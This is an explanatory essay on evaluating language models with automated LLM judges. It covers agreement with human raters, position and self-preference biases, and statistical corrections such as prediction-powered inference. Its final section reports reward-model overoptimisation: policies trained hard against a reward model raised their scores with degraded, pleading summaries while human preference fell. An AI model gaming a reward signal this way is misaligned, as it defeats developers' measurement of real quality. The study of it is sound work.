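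Han and Kim (2026) used a typical pairwise set-up in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. They prompted each judge to decide which response "better serves the user's request". The judge wrote up to three sentences of justification, then a verdict of A, B or tie. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. A model won a prompt only if the judge picked its answer both times, and every other combination counted as a tie. They then calculated win rates, counting each tie as half a win, and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to rank the models. Five judges produced 60,000 verdicts for about $157, or roughly a quarter of a cent each.

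Small changes to the prompt can greatly affect how accurately a language model judges answers. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. It could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was grading misled it. When the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before grading, it failed in 6 trials. When the researchers had it solve the problem first, without seeing the answers, and then put its solution in the grading prompt, it failed in 3.

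### Where the 80% figure comes from

The case for LLM judges began with a comparison between GPT-4 and people. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, collected answers from six models, and gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed 81% of the time. The paper reported in summary that GPT-4 agrees with people over 80% of the time, about as often as they agree with each other, and this became the standard justification for using LLM judges.

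Both percentages leave out ties, and the researchers counted a pair as a tie if GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. This removed about a third of the comparisons, mostly the hard ones. With them included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Guessing among the three verdicts would give 33%. GPT-4 still matches a rater as often as a second person does, but 85% is a poor estimate of how often it would do so across a whole test set.

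Dropping ties can also make a weaker judge look nearly as good as a stronger one. On 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 87% of the time when ties were excluded, and an early version of Claude agreed 84% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 64% and 53%. Claude gave inconsistent verdicts or ties more often, so the first calculation left out more of its difficult cases.

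The average also depends on the models compared. The six models in MT-Bench ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training in following instructions. GPT-4 agreed with the raters about 70% of the time on the most evenly matched pairs of models and nearly 100% of the time on the most unequal pairs. A developer comparing successive versions of one model can expect agreement closer to 70%.

When raters disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgement. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. GPT-4's judgements may have pointed out things the raters had missed, but they may also have persuaded some raters without being correct, as the trained policy's answers did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

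### Twenty-one judges in 2026

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran the largest test of LLM judges so far, with 21 models from nine providers and about 541,000 judgements. They used three benchmarks: MT-Bench, which supplied 2,391 comparisons with human preferences; JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct; and RewardBench, which has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

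| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.977 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.958 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.954 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.932 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.988 | 0.125 |
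| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.992 | 0.192 |

Across all 21 judges, kappa on MT-Bench was 33 to 41 points below raw agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to the correction for chance, but that can explain only part of it. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, well above any in the table. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. Raw agreement omits pairs that the human called a tie, while kappa appears to cover all three verdicts. If the three are about equally common, Claude Opus 4.6's kappa of 0.489 corresponds to 66% raw agreement, the same as GPT-4's on MT-Bench in 2023.

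Three years of progress in language models have hardly changed how well they match MT-Bench's human raters. This is likely because the raters agreed with each other only 63% of the time, which leaves little room for a better judge to score higher. The improvement is clear on JudgeBench, where the right answer doesn't depend on taste. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.309 to 0.606 on JudgeBench but only from 0.451 to 0.457 on MT-Bench.

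A judge's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another. The paper reports shifts of up to 14 places, but its table shows one of 15, with Llama 3.3 70B fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Some of these shifts mean little because the 21 judges are so close together on MT-Bench that a difference of 0.01 in kappa can move a judge several places. Llama's drop reflects a real difference, though, because it matched human preferences on MT-Bench about as well as the best judges but was among the worst at recognising correct answers on JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top four on all three benchmarks.

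Repeatability is how consistently a judge gives the same verdicts when it judges the same items again. The two most repeatable judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also had the strongest bias towards answers in one position. A judge can be both repeatable and biased, since one that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. High repeatability was also almost guaranteed because they ran every judge at temperature 0, which makes a model always choose its most probable next token.

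Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found the same thing on a small scale. Two small language model judges scored 300 answers three times each, and gave the same score all three times for 97% and 92% of the answers. Their scores correlated with those of nine human raters at only 0.28 and 0.34, although the raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.97. A developer should still check repeatability, because a judge whose scores vary at random adds noise to the results, but high repeatability is not evidence that the scores are right.

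Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias, the tendency to prefer longer answers. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. In an earlier, direct test, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating a list in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Norman and colleagues' result is encouraging but a little odd, because longer answers are often better and even an unbiased judge should favour them somewhat. It also comes from one prompt and one measure of the bias, so it isn't enough reason to drop length adjustment. Judges have also given high scores to outputs without useful content.

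The judges in this study also had their reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum, to make them comparable. They might do better with reasoning on, which is how many developers would run them.

### Reference answers and grading scales

LLM judges seem to match human raters much more closely when they have a correct answer to compare with. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 models and three human experts compared 1,994 answers with the correct ones and scored each as wrong, partly right or right. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.801. The researchers put 27 of the models in a top tier, where kappa with the experts was close to that figure.

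The researchers first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score, which 36 models achieved. Correlation alone isn't enough, because a judge that marks every answer 0.3 points too low can correlate almost perfectly with the experts' scores but rarely match them, a discrepancy that kappa detects. Four models agreed with the experts noticeably more than the experts agreed with each other. The researchers leave open whether those models were more reliable or were oversimplifying. Greater reliability is quite possible if some of the experts' disagreements were random errors.

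One of the four was Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024. Norman and colleagues found that the same model had the lowest kappa of the 21 judges on JudgeBench, at 0.271. A judge checking an answer against a reference mostly has to read carefully, but without the reference it has to know the answer or work it out, which Mixtral often couldn't do.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the range of a scale affects agreement. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students' average scores agreed most closely with the models' average scores on the 0–5 scale, where the intraclass correlation (which is 1 only when the scores themselves match) was 0.853. It was 0.840 on the 0–100 scale and 0.805 on the 0–10 scale.

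The type of task affected agreement far more than the scale did. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, 0.582 for the quality of summaries and 0.517 for MT-Bench. The pooled figure of 0.853 therefore overstates agreement on the open-ended tasks that developers most need judges for. With only 25 items per benchmark, the 0–5 scale's advantage on any one of them could easily be due to chance, and on MT-Bench the 0–10 scale did best. The safer conclusion is that developers should not compare scores given on different scales, because on open-ended tasks even a single judge was inconsistent across the three scales after the researchers had converted the scores to the same range.

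### Position bias

To measure position bias, researchers show the judge each pair in both orders. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that go to the first position. Qwen 3 8B's position bias of 0.192 means that it chose one position about 69% of the time. A judge that favors the first position on some pairs and the second on others can have a high flip rate but almost no position bias. MiniMax M2.7 flipped on 18% of MT-Bench pairs, but its position bias was 0.020.

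The best recent judges rarely change their verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did so on about 4% of pairs in MT-Bench and about 2% in JudgeBench. Most of the others changed their verdicts more often on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, and GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%. On ordinary users' prompts from Chatbot Arena, where the better answer is often a matter of taste, Han and Kim's five judges were consistent on 79% (GPT-6 Luna) to 89% (Claude Opus 5.5) of pairs.

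Position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Zheng and colleagues earlier tested an extreme case, in which GPT-3.5 generated both answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and Claude 24%. Even people could not always tell these answers apart, but comparing two versions of one model resembles this test more than comparing GPT-4 with LLaMA-13B does.

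The same judge can favour the first answer on one task and the second on another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 329 pairs of summaries, and on 273 of those it chose whichever summary came second. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a small position bias on MT-Bench (0.041), but on the summaries it chose whichever came second on 794 pairs and whichever came first on one. A correction estimated on one task may therefore worsen the bias on another.

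Judging every pair in both orders avoids the need for such an estimate. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of prompts and picks the first answer on the other 20%, and that a new version is truly better on 60% of prompts. Its win rate will be 68% if its answers always come first and 48% if they always come second. With both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as ties, it will be 58%. The new version still leads, but by less, so the developer needs more prompts to detect the improvement. Choosing the order at random gives the same 58% on average with half as many judgments, but with more noise.

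A developer can also try to make the judge less sensitive to order. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% by putting three worked examples in the prompt, which made each judgement four times as expensive. They cautioned that higher consistency might not mean higher accuracy. *DIAL* (2026) describes two other approaches, correcting individual verdicts afterwards and training the judge. Some developers who train judges reward the model for reaching the correct verdict in both orders.

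### Self-preference

A judge shows self-preference if it favours its own answers more than they deserve. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the team had too little data to draw a conclusion about self-preference.

Counting how often a judge picks its own answer can't settle the matter, because its answer may really be better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore used three other models as the gold evaluator and defined

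self-preference = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the gold evaluator gives them

When Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B, it gave its own a win rate of 52.3%. That was higher than the 50.0% Llama gave them but lower than the gold evaluator's 54.5%, so by the gold evaluator's measure Qwen underrated its own answers.

Chen and colleagues found large self-preference biases mostly in small judges. Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated itself by 41.7 points, and the 14B model by 2.1. The smaller biases are hard to interpret because the gold evaluator agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 pairs. The overall win rate calculated from its judgments differed from the annotators' by 3 points, which is more than the 14B model's bias.

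Small judges also often can't tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model which got a question wrong may be more or less guessing when it grades the answers, so it may pick its own wrong answer by chance. They took questions where the judge's answer was worse than a rival's and measured how often the judge still preferred its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer and measured how often the judge preferred that one. They count only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

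This control removed most of the apparent bias. Llama 3.1 8B preferred its own inferior answers 39.1% of the time on AlpacaEval, but only 6.8 percentage points of this remained after the control. Across four earlier experiments that the team reproduced, the control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

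The bias that remained was often larger in the bigger models. On the knowledge test MMLU, it rose from 2.8 points for the 3B version of Qwen2.5 to 19.3 for the 72B version. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' result because they averaged over all prompts, whereas Roytburg and colleagues looked only at those where the judge had done worse. There were 173 such questions for the 3B model and 50 for the 72B model. Bigger models seem to make fewer mistakes but to favor their own wrong answers more strongly. When Roytburg and colleagues compared only cases where the other model had given the same wrong answer, the results were similar though less precise, so a shared misconception probably isn't the whole explanation.

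These experiments used fairly old models. Han and Kim tested newer ones for a slightly different bias, a preference for models from the judge's own company. They compared each judge's verdicts with the votes of Chatbot Arena users on 4,000 pairs of answers. Relative to those voters, Claude Opus 5.5 favoured Anthropic's models 17 percentage points more than it favoured other companies' models, and the gap for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with Google's models was 19 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked Anthropic's models down by 14 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had no clear preference for its own company, but it overrated Anthropic's models by 25 points. A preference for the judge's own company can't explain that pattern. Some of the apparent favouritism could also be better judgement, since the voters may have been wrong.

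Familiarity is one plausible cause of self-preference. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour text they find predictable, and a model usually finds its own writing predictable. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) therefore records how probable each answer is under the judge, to see how much this explains any preference for answers from the judge's own model family. To reduce self-preference, Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in one style. The self-preference of the base Llama 3.1 8B model fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, which fits the familiarity explanation.

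Labels can also bias a judge independently of style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written text, so that the wording could not reveal the author. Self-preference disappeared when the source was hidden. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. A developer can easily hide the source, and can also choose a judge from a company whose models are not in the comparison, though such a judge can still have strong preferences, as GPT-6 Luna does.

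### Judging answers and ranking models

Developers usually care more about which model is better overall than about single verdicts. A judge that often errs on single answers can still identify the better model because, as with human raters, random errors mostly shrink that model's lead. But errors that favour one model's style can reverse the lead, however many prompts the developer uses.

Han and Kim's data contain both cases. They chose nine models and had each judge rank them, then compared its ranking with the voters'.

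| Judge | Kappa with voters | Kendall's tau with voters' ranking | Model pairs in a different order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 |

All five judges agreed poorly with individual votes. Their kappas were low partly because the researchers had removed pairs that voters called ties, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement, and partly because each pair had only one vote, from one possibly careless user. Yet Flash-Lite and Haiku ranked the models almost as the voters did. On 22 of the 23 model pairs where the voters had a clear favourite, 25 verdicts from either judge were enough to identify it reliably. On eight of those pairs, it took at least 50 human votes, so these two judges were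 less noisy than individual voters.

Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, the other three judges didn't always settle on the voters' favourite. Sonnet failed to do so on 6 of the 23 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16. Han and Kim had registered a prediction that the judges' median tau would be above 0.8, but it was 0.667. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may partly explain its poor results. The two larger Claude models did worse than the cheaper Haiku, possibly because they give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but the study didn't test this. A developer who wants to predict votes therefore can't assume that the most capable model will be the best judge.

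Other projects report much better results. In *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), the judge's kappa with human experts was 0.907, and three judges from different companies ranked models similarly, with rank correlations of at least 0.847. But *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that LLM judges reversed the human ordering of some search systems, placing every system that used a language model to rank results above the "oracle" systems that human assessors had preferred. If a judge's errors favour one kind of system, as they did there, the judge can rank that kind above a better one.

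A judge that ranks different models very well may still fail on two versions of the same model. Suppose a judge's bias toward bullet points adds 4 percentage points to the win rate of whichever model uses more of them. If one model truly beats another on 75% of prompts, its measured win rate will be between 71% and 79%, and the judge will still rank the two correctly. But if a new version of a model truly beats the old one on only 48% of prompts and uses more bullet points, its measured win rate will be 52%, and the developer will mistake it for an improvement. In a ranking of nine or twenty different models, most pairs are far enough apart that a bias of this size doesn't change their order, so a high tau is weak evidence that the judge can rank close pairs correctly.

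Some biases cancel out when a judge compares two versions of the same model. A judge that favours Anthropic's models will favour the old and new versions of Claude about equally. But a bias towards a certain format, length or confidence of tone will not cancel out if training has changed that feature. To find out whether a judge can compare two close versions accurately, a developer needs human verdicts on answers from those versions, or from two others that are just as close.

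## How can a few human labels correct many automated verdicts?

The human verdicts, or labels, that a developer collects to check a judge can also correct the judge's result on thousands of other prompts.

### A narrow interval around the wrong number

Running a judge on more prompts narrows the confidence interval around the win rate but does not correct errors that favour one side. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) illustrates this with a hypothetical question-answering system that is right 73.3% of the time. A hundred human labels leave a wide range of plausible values for that accuracy. Five thousand automated verdicts narrow the range but centre it around 70%, nearly ruling out the true figure, because the automated rater is slightly too harsh.

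Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) compared translation systems whose outputs people had already scored, in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* They used only GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, to calculate 95% intervals for the difference between two systems. The intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time.

A judge can even reverse a ranking. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) consider a judge that answers two-choice questions itself and marks other models by its own answers. If those models get everything right that the judge does, plus some questions it gets wrong, the best of them disagrees with the judge most often and comes last. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of MMLU benchmark questions correctly, badly misordered the ten best models when used as the judge.

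### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Suppose people prefer the new version on a share θ of prompts, with no ties. The judge recognises a true win with probability q1 and a true loss with probability q0. Its own win rate, p, includes the wins it recognises and the losses it mistakes for wins:

p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

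Suppose a judge favors the new version's style, so it correctly identifies 90% of that version's wins (q1 = 0.9) but only 70% of its losses (q0 = 0.7). If the judge gives the new version a win rate of 55%, the true win rate is 0.25 / 0.60, or about 42%, so the new version loses more often than it wins. Out of 100 prompts, the judge counts about 37.5 of the new version's 42 wins and 17.5 of its 58 losses as wins. It would give a majority to any version that truly wins more than a third of the time. When q0 and q1 are equal, the errors shrink a lead but can't reverse it.

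Developers have to estimate q0 and q1 from labels, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected win rate as approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

where n is the number of prompts with only a judge's verdict, and m1 and m0 are the numbers of labelled wins and losses. With 5,000 verdicts and 200 labels, the interval around 42% is about ±9.5 points, or 32% to 51%. It no longer excludes an even contest. Only 6% of the variance comes from the first term, so running the judge on more prompts would barely help. As the judge gets closer to guessing, the denominator approaches zero and the interval becomes uselessly wide.

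Lee and colleagues simulated this judge with 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels. Intervals from the raw win rate almost never contained the true value, except at a few win rates where the judge's two kinds of error canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, the intended rate. On votes from Chatbot Arena, with a tenth of the votes used as labels, the correction removed most of the bias for all six models tested.

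The correction didn't always improve the ranking of those models. In 100 random splits of the data, raw verdicts from Gemini 3 Flash never reproduced the voters' exact order, and corrected ones did so in 37. Raw verdicts from GPT-4.1 reproduced that order in 86% of splits, but the correction lowered this to 46% because the estimated error rates were so noisy. Using 40% of the votes as labels made the correction helpful again.

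A developer with 200 labels could also ignore the judge and report how often people preferred the new version. In the example, the interval around that rate would be ±6.8 points, narrower than the corrected one. If people prefer each version equally often, and the judge's error rate is the same whichever version they prefer, the correction gives a narrower interval than the labels alone only when the judge matches people more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval comparisons.

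The correction does poorly because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It leaves out their direct result, that people preferred the new version on about 83 of the 200 prompts.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses that information. A developer averages the judge's verdicts on the prompts without labels, then adds the average difference between the human and the judge on those with labels:

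estimate = mean judge verdict (unlabelled) + mean of (human − judge) (labelled)

Suppose an automated judge picks the new version on 55% of 5,000 unlabelled prompts. On 200 labelled prompts, the judge picks it 56% of the time and people pick it 43% of the time, so the judge's rate is 13 points too high. Subtracting 13 points from 55% gives an estimate of 42%. If the developer chooses the labelled prompts at random, the estimate is right on average, however bad the judge is.

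A bad judge can still add noise. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses PPI++, a refined version of PPI that multiplies every judge verdict in the formula by a number λ. At λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and at λ = 0 the judge's verdicts drop out. The developer picks the λ that gives the smallest variance. Gao and colleagues point out that even a judge that tends to disagree with people is useful, because λ can be negative.

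The table applies each method to the example, with 200 labels, 5,000 further verdicts and a true win rate of 42%.

| Method | 95% interval, typical width |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | ±1.4 points, around the wrong value (55%) |
| Error-rate correction | ±9.5 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 points |
| PPI | ±6.3 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.6 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples PPI has lower variance than the error-rate correction unless the judge is perfect. They also showed that no other standard method beats a well-tuned PPI++ when there are only two possible verdicts. They tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. A tenth of the votes served as the human labels. In three of the six combinations of judge and rival,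 90% confidence intervals computed from the uncorrected verdicts never contained the true win rate.

The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the error-rate correction, which is nearly the whole scale, and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. Even PPI++ may be no better than using the human labels alone. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 labels, and the textbook formula gives an interval about 23 to 26 points wide for that many labels without a judge. These judges predicted the votes poorly, with q0 + q1 between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is guessing.

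### How much labelling can a judge save?

The number of human labels saved depends on the correlation ρ between human and judge verdicts. When the judge has scored far more prompts than people have, PPI++ needs 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as human evaluation alone for the same precision. A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves a quarter of the labels.

Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, measured how many human labels this saves when estimating win rates. Off-the-shelf judges saved up to 12.2% of the labels, and judges trained further on existing human votes saved up to 24.8%. Boyeau and colleagues found that the method had the same effect as adding about 50% more labels, which is equivalent to saving a third, but they tested image classifiers.

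Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, ρ² is at most one half. The judge can then at best halve the number of human labels needed. For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and the judge catches all its failures but also rejects correct answers on another 10% of questions. The judge is right 90% of the time, but half of its rejections are mistakes and only people can tell which, so it would save 44% of the labels.

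The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that the developer labels a random sample, and that the method must be right on average. It covers every such method when the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts. For judges that give probabilities, it covers only PPI++, under a similar condition. The limit loosens as the judge improves. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, using it could be equivalent to having up to four times as many labels.

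In tests on MMLU with yes-or-no verdicts, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead, the gain was also slightly above two for Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the gain came close to two for some models but never reached it.

The theorem's condition often fails for a win rate between two close versions, because the model's "success rate" is then about 50% and most judges agree with people more often than that. The saving is still modest. In an even contest without ties, if a judge agrees with people at rate a and favours neither side, its verdicts have a correlation of 2a − 1 with theirs. Agreement of 66%, the rate for OpenAI's grader on GDPval, would save about 10% of the labels, and 80% would save 36%. Saving more than half takes agreement above 85%.

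Disagreement among raters also limits how many labels an automated judge can save. If each label is one person's vote and two people agree on a share h of prompts, even the best possible judge can save at most 2h − 1 of the labels in an even contest. That is 46% at the typical agreement rate of 73%, and 26% at Anthropic's 63%. The limit is the same whether raters disagree through carelessness or taste, because no judge can predict which rater will see a prompt.

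An automated judge that often agrees with people may still not reduce the number of human labels needed. If people prefer a new version in 90% of comparisons, a judge that always picks it agrees with them 90% of the time but saves no labels. Dorner and colleagues also calculate that, without correction or further assumptions, distinguishing models a point or two apart would require agreement above 99%.

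### How many labels to buy, and where to spend them

The table applies these savings to the sample sizes given earlier for an 80% chance of detecting a win rate of 55% or 52%.

| Saving from the judge | Labels to detect 55% | Labels to detect 52% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 780 | 4,900 |
| 12.2%, best off-the-shelf judge in Zhou and colleagues | 690 | 4,300 |
| 24.8%, best further-trained judge in Zhou and colleagues | 590 | 3,700 |
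| 50% | 390 | 2,450 |

A pilot of about a hundred labels gives a rough estimate of the correlation between the judge and human raters, and so of how many labels are needed. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) similarly derives sample sizes, and recommends collecting more human ratings on the kinds of item where the judge predicts those ratings poorly. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) split the prompts into groups, correct each group separately and combine the results. This narrows the confidence interval when the judge's accuracy varies between groups.

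Suppose a judge disagrees with people on 5% of coding prompts and 35% of writing prompts, without favouring either version. Under ordinary PPI, the best split of human labels gives each group a number proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the difference between human and judge verdicts. A writing prompt should then be about 2.6 times as likely to get a human label as a coding prompt. The developer must still weight each group by its share of all prompts when combining the results.

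For the error-rate correction, Lee and colleagues divide the labels between true wins and true losses. After a pilot with, for example, ten of each, the rule sets

m0 / m1 = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q0) / (1 − q1))

In the running example, this gives 117 losses and 83 wins. The rule suits questions with known answers better than preferences, because a developer doesn't know which comparisons are wins until people have labeled them. Choosing which comparisons to label by the automated judge's verdict instead would distort the error rates the labels are supposed to measure.

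Gao and colleagues found that the usual significance test for PPI can give too many false positives when there are few labels, and they offer a safer permutation test. Most of these methods also assume that earlier results don't influence which comparisons people label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops intervals for leaderboards that break this assumption by using the votes so far to choose the next pair of models.

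### When the correction fails

A judge's error rates can change as the policy is trained, so reusing old rates to save on labels can give the wrong result. Suppose the rates in the running example came from an older policy, and training has since made the new policy's bad answers more convincing, so that q0 falls from 0.7 to 0.6. If the new policy truly wins 42% of the time, the judge will prefer it 61% of the time. Correcting that figure with the old rates gives 51%, so the developer sees a narrow lead instead of a clear loss.

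*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with one set of error rates can make the comparison worse. Mistral Large was one of two judges that graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (q0 + q1 was 1.09) but did better on Qwen's (1.38). PPI++, with labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

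Fiedler advises developers to report q0 and q1 for each model and check whether q0 + q1 differs between them. If it clearly differs, the models should not share rates, but sharing can still be unsafe when no difference is found. In mathematics, the two models performed almost equally well and q0 + q1 did not differ significantly between them, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

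PPI can't reliably reuse old labels either. Suppose a judge's error rates stay at the values in the example, but the new version wins 25% of the labelled comparisons and 50% of the rest. Ordinary PPI will give 40% on average, while the error-rate correction will give the right answer, 50%. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction for this reason. But it has this advantage when only the win rate has changed, and training a policy may well change the judge's error rates too. Labelling a fresh random sample of the new version's comparisons avoids both problems, and PPI++ is then the better choice.

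The judge itself can also change. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update the models they host without notice. Such a change is cheaper to correct for, because a developer can run the changed judge on comparisons that people have already labelled.

None of these methods can detect a mistake that the human raters share. In the earlier example, where a worse version's confident errors fooled most raters, a perfect correction would bring the judge's win rate to the raters' misleading 56%. Dorner and colleagues note that their analysis also applies to crowdworkers who stand in for experts. A developer can therefore treat hurried raters as another cheap judge and correct them with fewer, careful expert labels, though the same limits on the saving apply.

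## What happens to a reward model's score when a model is trained on it?

When developers train a policy to raise a reward model's score, the score can keep rising after the answers have started to get worse. To measure this, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early, 1.3-billion-parameter version of their reward model. Each policy had a different KL penalty, so some stayed close to the starting model and others moved far from it. Contractors then compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people.

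Light training on the reward model's score improved the summaries. With harder training, the reward model predicted further gains, but the contractors' preference fell short of the prediction and then dropped. Eventually the score was anti-correlated with human preference.

One heavily trained policy had a KL divergence of 250 from the starting model, compared with 14 and 18 for the two policies the team finally used. It summarised a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed by swearing and a plea for help. It wrote similar summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a girlfriend who kept talking to her ex, though the summaries still gave the rough gist.

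The pleading probably arises because many of the posts ask for advice, so a good summary often ends with a question. The team took summaries of posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The final 1.3B reward model scored the version with the pointless question higher about 66% of the time, while the 6.7B model did so only about 25% of the time. If the early reward model had the same weakness as the 1.3B model, a policy could raise its score by adding a plea for help to every summary.

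Stiennon and colleagues also tried an older target, ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. They used best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The starting model writes n summaries, up to 2,048 in this test, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Human preference for the summaries selected by ROUGE peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

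ROUGE also became less informative as the policies improved, even though nobody had trained them on it. On pairs of summaries from the starting model, ROUGE agreed with the contractors about 57% of the time. On pairs from the policy trained with human feedback, it agreed with them about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward model still agreed with them 62% of the time. Part of ROUGE's decline may be because the summaries in these pairs were closer in quality, since the contractors also agreed with one another less often on them.

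A developer can't detect overoptimisation by calculating the reward score on new prompts. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimised policy earns more reward on new prompts too, but the reward no longer tracks what people want.

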